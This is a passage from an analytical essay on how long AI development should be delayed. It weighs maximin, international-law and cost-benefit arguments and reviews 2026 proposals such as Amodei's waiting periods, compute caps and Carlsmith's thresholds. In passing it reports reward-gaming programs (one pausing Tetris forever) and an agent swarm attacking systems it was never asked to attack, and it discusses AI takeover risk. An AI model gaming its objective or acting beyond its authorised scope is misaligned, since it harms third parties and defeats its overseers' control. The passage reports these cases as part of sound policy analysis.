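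A regulator also cannot look for a policy that passes under every way of grouping the decisions, because different groupings give opposite answers. Vredenburgh expects politicians to group the decisions according to their habits of thought, and their record on climate change suggests that they will look at one decision at a time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see more promise in an alternative, in which an accident frightens people into a ban. But a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims as a means, which many people think is wrong.

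A government could avoid the problem by setting a limit on total risk. If it allows 1 percent for all future models and expects a hundred of them, each may add about 0.01 percent. This would make Vredenburgh's principle specific, but the government would have chosen both the total and the number of models it covers. Delay raises a similar problem. Each extra month of a pause does little harm, so a government that renews the pause monthly may never ask whether ten years of it would do more harm than good.

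Some of the harm may also come from many systems together, as in a financial crisis, where banks run down their reserves for years before a shock exposes them. For such risks, Vredenburgh favours monitoring and testing how well whole social systems would withstand a shock, modelled on central banks' stress tests. She adds that these methods still need developing for AI, and does not specify how resilient a society should be.

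### From maximin to reasonable care

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that uncertainty about AI's future is irreducible and therefore justifies a "precautionary, maximin approach" to regulating it. They don't think a large-scale calamity is very likely, and they consider an existential catastrophe even less likely. But companies have little commercial reason to be careful, and designers cannot list everything they want an AI system to avoid. For example, one program rewarded for lasting as long as possible at Tetris learned to pause the game forever. Another, meant to stop two trains from colliding, kept both from ever moving. A summary on Arbel's website lists their recommended measures, including review in advance, licensing, and special attention to dangerous lines of work such as AI that improves itself.

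Tokson (2024) makes the same case in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, in reply to critics who say governments should ignore catastrophic risks from AI because nobody can quantify them. He argues that maximin favours meaningful regulation over waiting to see what happens. He calls SB 1047, a California bill, a step in the right direction. The bill, which the governor vetoed about two weeks after the article appeared, would have required developers of the most advanced models to be able to shut them down, to assess whether they could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and to take reasonable care to prevent such harm.

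This is much less than maximin seems to require. A developer can take reasonable care and still fail, so maximin ranks SB 1047 no higher than having no law. If it favours anything, it favours a permanent ban, for much the same reason that the second program kept the trains still.

So the moderation must come from elsewhere. Tokson says that regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", but a reduction in risk is a change in probability, and maximin doesn't use probabilities. He needs a weaker rule, such as preferring whichever policy makes the worst case less likely. That rule doesn't require exact figures, and it favours SB 1047 over nothing. But it also favours a stricter law over SB 1047, and it gives no reason to stop short of a ban unless the ban would bring dangers of its own.

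Tokson briefly concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the uncertain benefits of the innovation it impedes probably outweigh the uncertain harms of AI. Someone who accepts this can support modest requirements because their burden is small and oppose a ban because its burden is too great, but that is a cost-benefit judgment and does not rely on maximin.

The second half of his article further weakens the case for maximin by arguing that experts can estimate the risk of extinction. They would multiply the chances that people build extremely capable AI, that they fail to align it with human interests, and that it then destroys humanity. Earlier cases give some guide to each chance, such as programs that already beat people at chess and species that humans have driven extinct. If the three chances were 50, 40 and 50 percent, the risk would be 10 percent. Anyone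 who trusts such an estimate, even roughly, no longer faces the kind of uncertainty that was supposed to justify maximin.

### A legal duty without a legal standard

An argument from international law can avoid choosing a decision rule by showing that states have already accepted a duty. The law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden make this kind of argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that so many AI experts are alarmed that the threat from AI meets the Rio Declaration's threshold of serious or irreversible damage, and that states now apply the precautionary principle well beyond the environment. In the 1991 climate negotiations, Vanuatu's ambassador said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," arguing that small islands could not safely wait for conclusive evidence.

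The second premise is the right to life, which obliges states both to refrain from killing people and to protect them from foreseeable threats. Human rights bodies have applied this duty to dangers that had not yet materialised, such as a reservoir built close to people's homes and a rise in sea level ten or fifteen years away. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden conclude that states must regulate AI even though scientists disagree about whether it threatens human survival.

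The conclusion depends on a contested reading of the law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. Even if the reading is correct, the duty does not specify how much protection states must provide. States must have laws for licensing and supervising a dangerous activity, but courts allow them latitude, called a margin of appreciation, in choosing the means. The three authors leave the form of AI regulation to later work.

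An interference with life is lawful only if it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and they argue that no aim, whether medical research or national defence, could justify human extinction. Few people would disagree, but a regulator has to decide whether such an aim could justify a small chance of extinction. Extinction could be disproportionate to any aim without every risk of it being disproportionate. States, for example, license reservoirs and chemical plants knowing that some of them will fail.

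They come closest to specifying an amount when they discuss shifting the burden of proof to developers. They think no government should allow an AI product onto the market until people fully understand its potential adverse effects. They acknowledge that this interpretation of precaution does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

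A developer who bears the burden of proof also needs to know the standard of proof. The economist Kim Kaivanto distinguishes the two in a comparison with the courts. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto 2025) equates proof beyond reasonable doubt with a probability above 99 percent. It reports figures of 90, 95 and 99.8 percent for the standard in continental European civil law, which is the full conviction of the judge. One extreme version of precaution demands scientific evidence that the damage will not occur, which taken literally means a probability of 100 percent. Suppose the risk that a system would cause a catastrophe starts at 20 percent, and its developer has to prove by each standard that it would not.

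| Required probability of safety | Delay if half the risk goes each year | Delay if a tenth goes each year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.0 year | 6.6 years |
| 95 percent | 2.0 years | 13.2 years |
| 99 percent | 4.3 years | 28.4 years |
| 99.8 percent | 6.6 years | 43.7 years |
| 100 percent | no end | no end |

Every row has the same burden of proof. A demand for full understanding probably belongs near the bottom of the table, where the delay is very long or endless.

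### Forgone benefits and the reply from cost-effectiveness

Opponents object that precautionary arguments count the harm AI might do but omit the benefits people lose by waiting. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2022) argues that the case against regulating AI for existential risk at present is overwhelming. He says regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable. He adds that national rules might give rogue states an advantage and that nobody could verify an international agreement. He would instead subsidise safe kinds of AI, which would also build knowledge of the dangers, and postpone regulation until regulators know more.

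McGinnis wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and anyone who relies on the premise that the danger is not imminent has to recheck it each year. He also wants regulation to wait for greater knowledge, much as advocates of a pause want development to wait for it. His advice therefore has the same fault that critics find in precaution, because greater knowledge is not a definite stopping point.

In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin give more examples of the harm precaution can do. They cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnutrition in African countries that delayed approving them. They also note that in 2017 a taxi industry group urged New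 York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years because it feared for drivers' jobs. They propose replacing precaution with an innovation principle, under which governments would encourage new technology and regulate only where the potential harms are more than minor and other safeguards would not be enough.

Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. They therefore agree with the people they criticise about the principle, but deny that it applies to AI, quoting scientists who compare a robot uprising to someone accidentally building a space station out of Lego. Kaivanto classes their position as a mirror image of the most extreme form of precaution. That seems too harsh, since they allow regulation case by case. But their phrases, such as "more than minor", are as indefinite as anything in the precautionary principle.

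Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reply that international law already takes costs into account. The Rio Declaration requires cost-effective measures, and the 1992 climate convention calls for global benefits at the lowest possible cost. They rightly insist that this differs from cost-benefit analysis, since a government can look for the cheapest way to reach a target, as Steel recommends, without asking whether the target is worth reaching.

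The reply shows that precaution need not be wasteful, but it doesn't answer McGinnis's objection that the protection may not be worth even its lowest price. The indeterminacy critique also still holds for amounts, because the reply, like Steel's procedure, needs a target from somewhere else. Kaivanto argues that cost-effectiveness analysis has questionable assumptions of its own, so he reads "cost-effective measures" as requiring benefits to exceed costs. His reading gives an amount, but only by turning precaution into cost-benefit analysis, which the three lawyers wanted to keep separate from it.

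*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* could instead rely on a European Union court ruling it cites, which told authorities to put health, safety and the environment before economic interests. That priority would decide the question for many products, since a cheaper pesticide is only an economic benefit. But the benefits of AI include treatments for disease, and the paper itself mentions a United Nations recommendation that states use AI to protect the right to life. Since health and the right to life are reasons both for delay and against it, putting them before money doesn't show how long to wait.

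Kaivanto proposes comparing two mistakes, wrongly blocking a technology and wrongly allowing it. A regulator should block the technology if wrongly blocking it would do far less harm than wrongly allowing it, and permit it if the reverse holds. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. The width of this middle range depends partly on how well scientists can distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. If they cannot distinguish them at all, the range disappears and the regulator should avoid the more harmful mistake. Regulators also need to name a particular measure to make the comparison, because an unnecessary six-month licence review and an unnecessary ban do very different amounts of harm.

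For cases in the middle range, Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited length and scale under a regulator's supervision. A small trial limits the losses from wrongly allowing a system and gives regulators evidence for their decision. This is a real stopping rule, based on an estimate of losses. But it assumes that the effects of a mistake stay inside the sandbox, which is doubtful for the kind of AI system that could cause a catastrophe.

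### Back to cost-benefit analysis

Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) would abandon the precautionary principle. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, proposes changes to Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to American agencies on analysing regulations, and calls the principle "practically indeterminate". A policymaker facing a possible pandemic cannot use maximin, because no policy eliminates the worst case, and looser versions of the principle amount to little more than an instruction to do something. Some defenders limit the principle to threats above a threshold of plausibility, but a sensible threshold would differ between a nuclear accident and a leaked pathogen. Setting it also takes numbers that the policymaker could use instead for a cost-benefit analysis.

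Phillips-Robins also agrees with Friedman that policymakers cannot do without probabilities. On this view, a government that does nothing about AI is betting that doing nothing is best. The argument shows that governments cannot avoid choosing, but it doesn't give them good estimates. Waiting ten years is consistent with many combinations of risk, rate of safety progress and value of what the world loses by waiting.

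An agency that has the necessary estimates can use cost-benefit analysis to calculate how much delay or safety margin is justified. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that value, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $6 trillion, and an agency should accept any delay that achieves this reduction for less. Other estimates are far higher. If the cost were ten times Posner's figure, the same reduction would be worth $60 trillion.

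Phillips-Robins admits that the method can break down for the worst risks. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from climate change is infinite, which would imply spending almost all of the world's income on preventing it. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss at the value of human extinction, but then the answer depends heavily on the cap. A tiny chance of averting extinction can also outweigh a near certainty of saving thousands of lives. Phillips-Robins responds to such cases partly by distrusting very large claims, because a claim that a policy will save billions of lives, unlike a claim that it will save ten, suggests a mistake in the analysis. This is in tension with Price's view that a larger possible harm is a reason to listen more carefully, although a regulator could follow both by investigating the claim while doubting the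 number.

The amended circular would therefore require agencies to support their figures with a qualitative case for the policy. It would not specify how much that case may change the result, so an agency whose figures supported a ten-year delay and whose qualitative case supported a two-year delay would have to use its own judgment. Phillips-Robins advises agencies to treat the figures as "suggestive indicators of the direction policy should take". Defenders of the precautionary principle make about the same claim for it.

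## How long a delay people have asked for, and why

Philosophers and lawyers rarely attach a length to precaution, but campaigners, legislators and heads of AI companies have proposed delays ranging from 14 days to indefinite. They give four kinds of reasons. Some think safety work needs the amount of time they ask for. Others consider how waiting would postpone whatever good AI would do. Some ask only for what companies or voters might accept, and others fear that a less careful developer will overtake them while they wait. Only the first kind of reason is precautionary in the strict sense, and people seldom support it with a calculation.

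### From six months to no end date

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a precautionary reason to pause, but the letter contains no argument that six months would be enough. A system with a 20 percent risk would take more than four years to meet that standard, by Kaivanto's figure for it, even if safety work halved the risk each year. Six months was probably a guess at what companies might agree to.

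Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023. The question, he says, was always what anyone would do with the extra months. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Using them to study alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a month of delay would have added very little safety in 2023 and would add much more now, so the value of a delay depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts.

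The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. Writing in *Time* magazine that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities at the time, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. His comparison is one of the few attempts to justify a particular length of delay on precautionary grounds, but it is only an analogy, because the history of AI doesn't determine how long safety research takes.

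In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for an international treaty with no end date. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have since drafted such an agreement, known as Plan S. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until development can go ahead without the danger of catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses both proposals in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the effort required to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The comparison answers the objection that a halt would be too hard or too expensive, but it doesn't show how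 long the halt should last.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The traits determine which systems the ban covers, but not how many years of caution would be enough.

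The philosopher Toby Ord cares less about the length of a delay than about what happens if nobody acts. In an interview recorded in July 2026 with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord preferred a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Ord thinks humanity has not established that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the legitimacy to create it. His argument is precautionary and, like the Wingspread statement, puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, but it does not settle how strong their case has to be.

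Philosophers have discussed far longer delays. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites William MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might reflect for "a million years" before taking irreversible steps. It also cites an older argument by Bostrom that lowering existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years. If civilisation could flourish for more than a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point is worth more than ten million of those years. This conclusion follows only if the lives of all future people count as much as those of people alive now. When Bostrom instead counted only existing people, the best delay was in many cases a few years at most.

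### The pacing dispute of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI. They think AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because society may need "the option to buy time", but they do not ask for a delay of any length. Rivalry puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone, which is why the signatories don't simply do so themselves.

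Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. So he proposed pacing AI development in three steps: putting outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

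Amodei believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and they used that time to advance alignment. This is a precautionary reason, and it depends on how fast safety work progresses, for which he gives no figure. In the earlier example, two years lower a 20 percent risk to 5 percent if safety work halves it each year, but only to about 16 percent if safety work removes a tenth of it each year, which few people would call a great reduction. Rivalry also shaped his request, because he wanted a coordinated slowdown that would preserve the United States' lead.

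Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), brings the lengths down to weeks and months. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Instead of a pause, he proposes three measures.

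1. By law, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
2. Anthropic would try a 14-day version of this rule on its own.
3. Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

The waiting period is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without any human understanding of the process, but Amodei doesn't derive 60 or 90 days from this precautionary purpose. A similar proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), comes closer to deriving a length. Its wait starts at 10 days and may rise to 90. The wait should grow because more capable models have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only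 in long tasks or when many agents work together. The length then depends on how long a useful test takes, which researchers can find out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much longer wait, under which companies could use an AI system for AI research only nine months or more after training it.

Anthropic said its six-week delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The aims are precautionary, and the willingness to extend makes the delay partly conditional. But Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot by comparing it with the gaps between competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining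 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That comparison shows how much Anthropic gave up, but not how much safer the next model will be.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but rejects its suggestion that the right choices can make the risk very small without much international coordination. His group thinks making the risk very small would require "many years of slowdown", because nobody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping on the research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the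 slowdown required. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused and raced ahead, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

Amodei and Lifland both want the risk to become very small. They disagree mainly about how fast safety work can lower it, and neither offers a measurement. Amodei thinks close rivals limit how long a careful developer can wait, whereas Lifland sees their closeness as a reason to make them wait too. If safety takes many years and the lead is less than one, a country acting alone cannot both make AI safe and keep its lead, whatever precautionary principle it adopts.

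Other critics asked for conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good practice and moderate caution will be enough. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Some instead set a deadline for starting a pause. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment during a rapid acceleration of AI research, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. That figure comes from a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive and doesn't specify how long the pause should last.

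### Stated length and effective delay

A six-week pause in one activity, such as pretraining, postpones dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime, and the postponed training run can use whatever they learn. Safety depends on the effective delay, which is the time by which a measure postpones some dangerous level of capability.

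The AI Futures Project estimated this with its model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The model tracks two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and, later, AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table gives the median results. Its last column uses the earlier example of a 20 percent risk that halves each year, a fairly optimistic rate, to show how much the extra time would reduce the risk.

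| Measure | Stated length | Effective delay | Risk left, from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 6 weeks, once | 2 to 3 days | 19.9 percent |
| Anthropic's waiting period, if it lasts throughout the acceleration | 14 days per model | about 2 weeks to the first milestone, 4 weeks to the second | 19 percent |
| Proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days per model | about 2 months to the first milestone, 3.5 to 5 months to the second | 15 to 16 percent |
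| Cap of 15 percent on research compute | from January 2027 | about a year | 10 percent |

For the waiting periods, the last column uses the delay to the second milestone. The 14-day wait sounds shorter than the six-week delay but slows progress far more, because it applies to every new model and keeps each one out of research for a while. The estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland stresses that these results are highly uncertain, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

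Dewi Gould and J Bostock ran the same model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the delays are this short because research carries on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he argued for in September. Because they used the same model, their result supports the AI Futures Project's arithmetic but doesn't test its assumptions. If AI speeds up research less than the model assumes, the waiting period would also postpone superintelligence less, since it works by withholding that help.

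A delay of a year appears only in the last row. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026), another proposal from the AI Futures Project, would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In its example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on such research, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on other research, including safety. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. It would then move compute from capabilities to customers and safety. A cap of 15 percent would leave the example company's capability research with less than a quarter of the compute it has now.

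Larsen and Dean call the estimate of a year rough. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan S. So the year is long enough to negotiate a longer delay, and feasibility explains its length better than precaution does. The online version of the proposal has a slider from faster to slower. Larsen and Dean can say what each setting does, but they have no principle for choosing one. To enforce any setting, an auditor would need a workable line between capability research and everything else, and Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

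A measure can have benefits besides effective delay. Lifland thinks the 14-day trial is also useful as practice for longer waits. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could speed up safety progress, which can be worth more than extra time.

### Slowing down or stopping

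The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks adjusting the length of such measures misses the point. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick they can hardly see a hand in front of them. In his analogy, Amodei's September proposal was like slowing down to about 50 km/h, but the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, Häggström thinks his figure of 50 was too generous and that he should have said 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

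Häggström bases this on his own calculation. If Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach the point where it can no longer stop its AI, and no progress happens during the waits, the 14-day rule delays that point by six times 14 days, or 84 days. He considers both assumptions favourable to Amodei. Gould and Bostock's estimate, which allows for research during the waits, is 37 days, less than half as long.

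Whether a driver in fog must stop depends on how far ahead they can see. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h and 28 metres from 50 km/h, so slowing to 50 is enough for a driver who can see 40 metres ahead but not for one who can see only a metre. For AI, visibility is the ability of tests to reveal a danger before a developer reaches it. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, so he thinks developers can see some distance. Häggström thinks they can see almost nothing. If he is right, no speed of development is safe, but that doesn't tell developers how long to pause. Somebody also has to do the research during a pause, because ignorance about AI doesn't clear by itself as fog does.

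Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't. He argues that someone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. This has some appeal as a moral principle for one company, but it doesn't guarantee the world much delay. Carlsmith notes that when one developer stops, the others go on creating the danger, although the one that stops can help by publishing safety research. Häggström's answer is that Anthropic should also raise awareness, in the hope that others will follow.

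Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argues in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) that AI development should pause as soon as possible. Many people agree that developers should stop at some point, but would wait until AI is as capable as it can safely be, because it could then help with safety research during the pause. Some also assume that there is a limited amount of "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, which it would be foolish to use too early. Grace responds that stopping takes time, so nobody can stop at the precise moment they choose. She also argues that a society that has paused once will find it much easier to pause again, so an early pause may add to the credit. Finally, she argues that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that waiting for confidence that they are dangerous would mean starting far too late.

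This rests on the judgment that stopping too little is far worse than stopping too much, which is plausible because people can end an unnecessary pause but cannot undo extinction. How much that judgment adds to the delay depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk. In the scoring used earlier, making extinction ten times as bad added about three years to the best delay at the faster rate. At the slower rate, the best option became never building at all. People who agree with Grace could therefore ask for a few more years or for a permanent stop.

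Readers of the post raised doubts about whether pausing gets easier with practice. One said people may have become less willing to accept such measures again after the pandemic. Another gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely, saying the policy might lose its supporters if a country paused alone while the danger was visibly low and China caught up. A third thought the developer's lead over others who keep going is usually what limits a pause, but matters much less if the pause is international.

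*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (MichaelDickens, 2026) gives a further argument for stopping early. Once AI can do most jobs, the money at stake will make stopping harder. Enforcement will also be harder, because AI that speeds up safety research will also let a few people in a garage do research that used to take a team of experts. However, unemployment might make voters demand a pause, and Dickens hopes it will. These points concern when to begin a pause. They affect its length indirectly, because a pause that starts with weaker AI may need to be longer if the AI available during it contributes less to safety research.

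### Whether a pause would ever end

Opponents also worry that a pause would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* suggests that a government could ban AI permanently out of fear, as many have banned human cloning, or extend a pause meant to be temporary. Investors could also make a pause permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a self-sustaining surge of investment that will be difficult to restart after a pause, so a pause probably means a long AI winter. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

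This worry can change the best length of a pause. In the scoring used earlier, if safety work halves the risk each year, a ten-year wait scores 80, a two-year wait 41 and never building 0. If the ten-year wait had an even chance of becoming permanent, its score would fall to 40, just below the 41 for a two-year wait that was certain to end. But the worry cannot justify building at once, which scores −120, unless one also believes, as wolajacy does, that never building superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe.

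Grace's point about practice is a partial reply. If a society that has paused once can do it again, the first pause doesn't need to be very long, because development can resume and then stop again when the danger grows. But the arrangements that make it easy to pause again would also make it easy to prolong a pause. One commenter on her post expects advocates to demand access to the laboratories, then a halt to development, and finally a permanent halt. Another supports discussing the conditions for lifting a pause now, and doubts that a pause could start without such a framework.

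Ord is less worried that a moratorium would become permanent. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, he accepts that one could backfire by provoking a backlash, or by leaving many developers just below the permitted level with growing stocks of chips, ready to race once it lifts. It could also come to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain. He cites human cloning as well, but as an encouraging example, because scientists gained the ability and then largely lost interest in using it. Opponents of a pause fear the loss of interest and investment, which Ord sees as a way a moratorium could succeed. They disagree about whether humanity needs superintelligence within any particular time, and the risk from AI doesn't settle that.

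### When restraint is worth its cost

Carlsmith gives the most explicit account of how long to wait. He starts with an ideal case in which everyone slows down together and decides rationally when to resume, and the slowdown has no side effects apart from the delay. Even then, waiting has downsides. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, could also destroy civilisation, and Carlsmith puts that risk at 0.1 percent a year. Assuming superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

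Carlsmith thinks safety research can easily do better than that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The table applies his threshold to the earlier example, starting from a 20 percent risk and waiting as long as the next year's reduction in risk outweighs the loss from waiting. The delays in its second row match those found earlier by weighing catastrophes only against each other.

| What a year of waiting costs | If half the risk goes each year | If a tenth goes each year |
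|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points, counting deaths of people now alive | wait 4 years, go ahead at a risk of 1.3 percent | wait 10 years, go ahead at 7 percent |
| 0.1 points, counting only threats to civilisation | wait 7 years, go ahead at 0.2 percent | wait 29 years, go ahead at 0.9 percent |

At the slower rate in the first row, a 7 percent risk of catastrophe remains after ten years, but the rule calls for going ahead because another year would remove slightly less than 0.7 points. A precautionary target of 1 percent would forbid going ahead. Carlsmith accepts this kind of uncomfortable result. Some advocates of restraint write as though restraint were worthwhile even against a risk of 1 percent or less, whatever the rate of safety progress, or demand something like a formal proof of safety before anyone resumes. He thinks such high absolute standards can mislead people, because what matters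 is how much the next year of delay would reduce the risk and what would be lost by waiting.

Carlsmith's own estimate for the ideal case is "at least a few years", and potentially quite a bit longer. This is partly because he gives great weight to future generations, which makes the second row more important than the first. He openly presents the estimate as a cost-benefit judgment. He also notes that the background risk may change during the pause. Waiting becomes more dangerous if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build, and safer if it helps people defend themselves.

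Outside the ideal case, the right delay depends on what rivals do. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. If one country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent, and if its rival does, 60 percent. If both go slowly, it is 10 percent. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, since winning lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent and gives it the better position afterwards. If it expects its rival to go slowly, it should probably do the same, since rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Whether both rush or both go slowly, neither has a reason to switch alone, so a country that assumes its rival will never slow down may help make that true. Amodei takes the rivals' speed as given when he argues that six weeks is a long time in a close race, whereas a proposal such as Plan S is meant to change it.

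An agreement would also have to hold for as long as the safety work takes. Governments can count chips, but monitoring research into better algorithms is much harder, and each improvement makes any computing power outside the agreement's control more useful. Carlsmith expects this to limit how long international restraint can last, and doubts that governments could sustain a halt for several decades. He would therefore let safety research on actual AI systems continue during any slowdown, and would decide at each new level of capability whether to go further.

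## How much assurance is demanded, and how much risk may remain

Carlsmith proposes deciding level by level whether AI development should go further, which requires a condition for saying yes. Several proposals, laws and company policies set such conditions instead of dates. Some demand evidence that a system is safe, and others cap the risk that may remain. A condition can end a delay only if somebody can check whether it has been met, and somebody must also choose how strict to make it.

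### Scientific consensus and public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice.

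Pollsters can measure public support, but the Statement doesn't specify how large a majority would have to favour going ahead. Hardin reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) that 64 percent of Americans in the institute's own poll said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

A survey could also measure scientific consensus, once someone had decided which scientists to ask and how many of them must agree. Deciding what they must agree on is harder. Even if every scientist put the risk of extinction at 2 percent, they might still disagree about whether 2 percent is safe.

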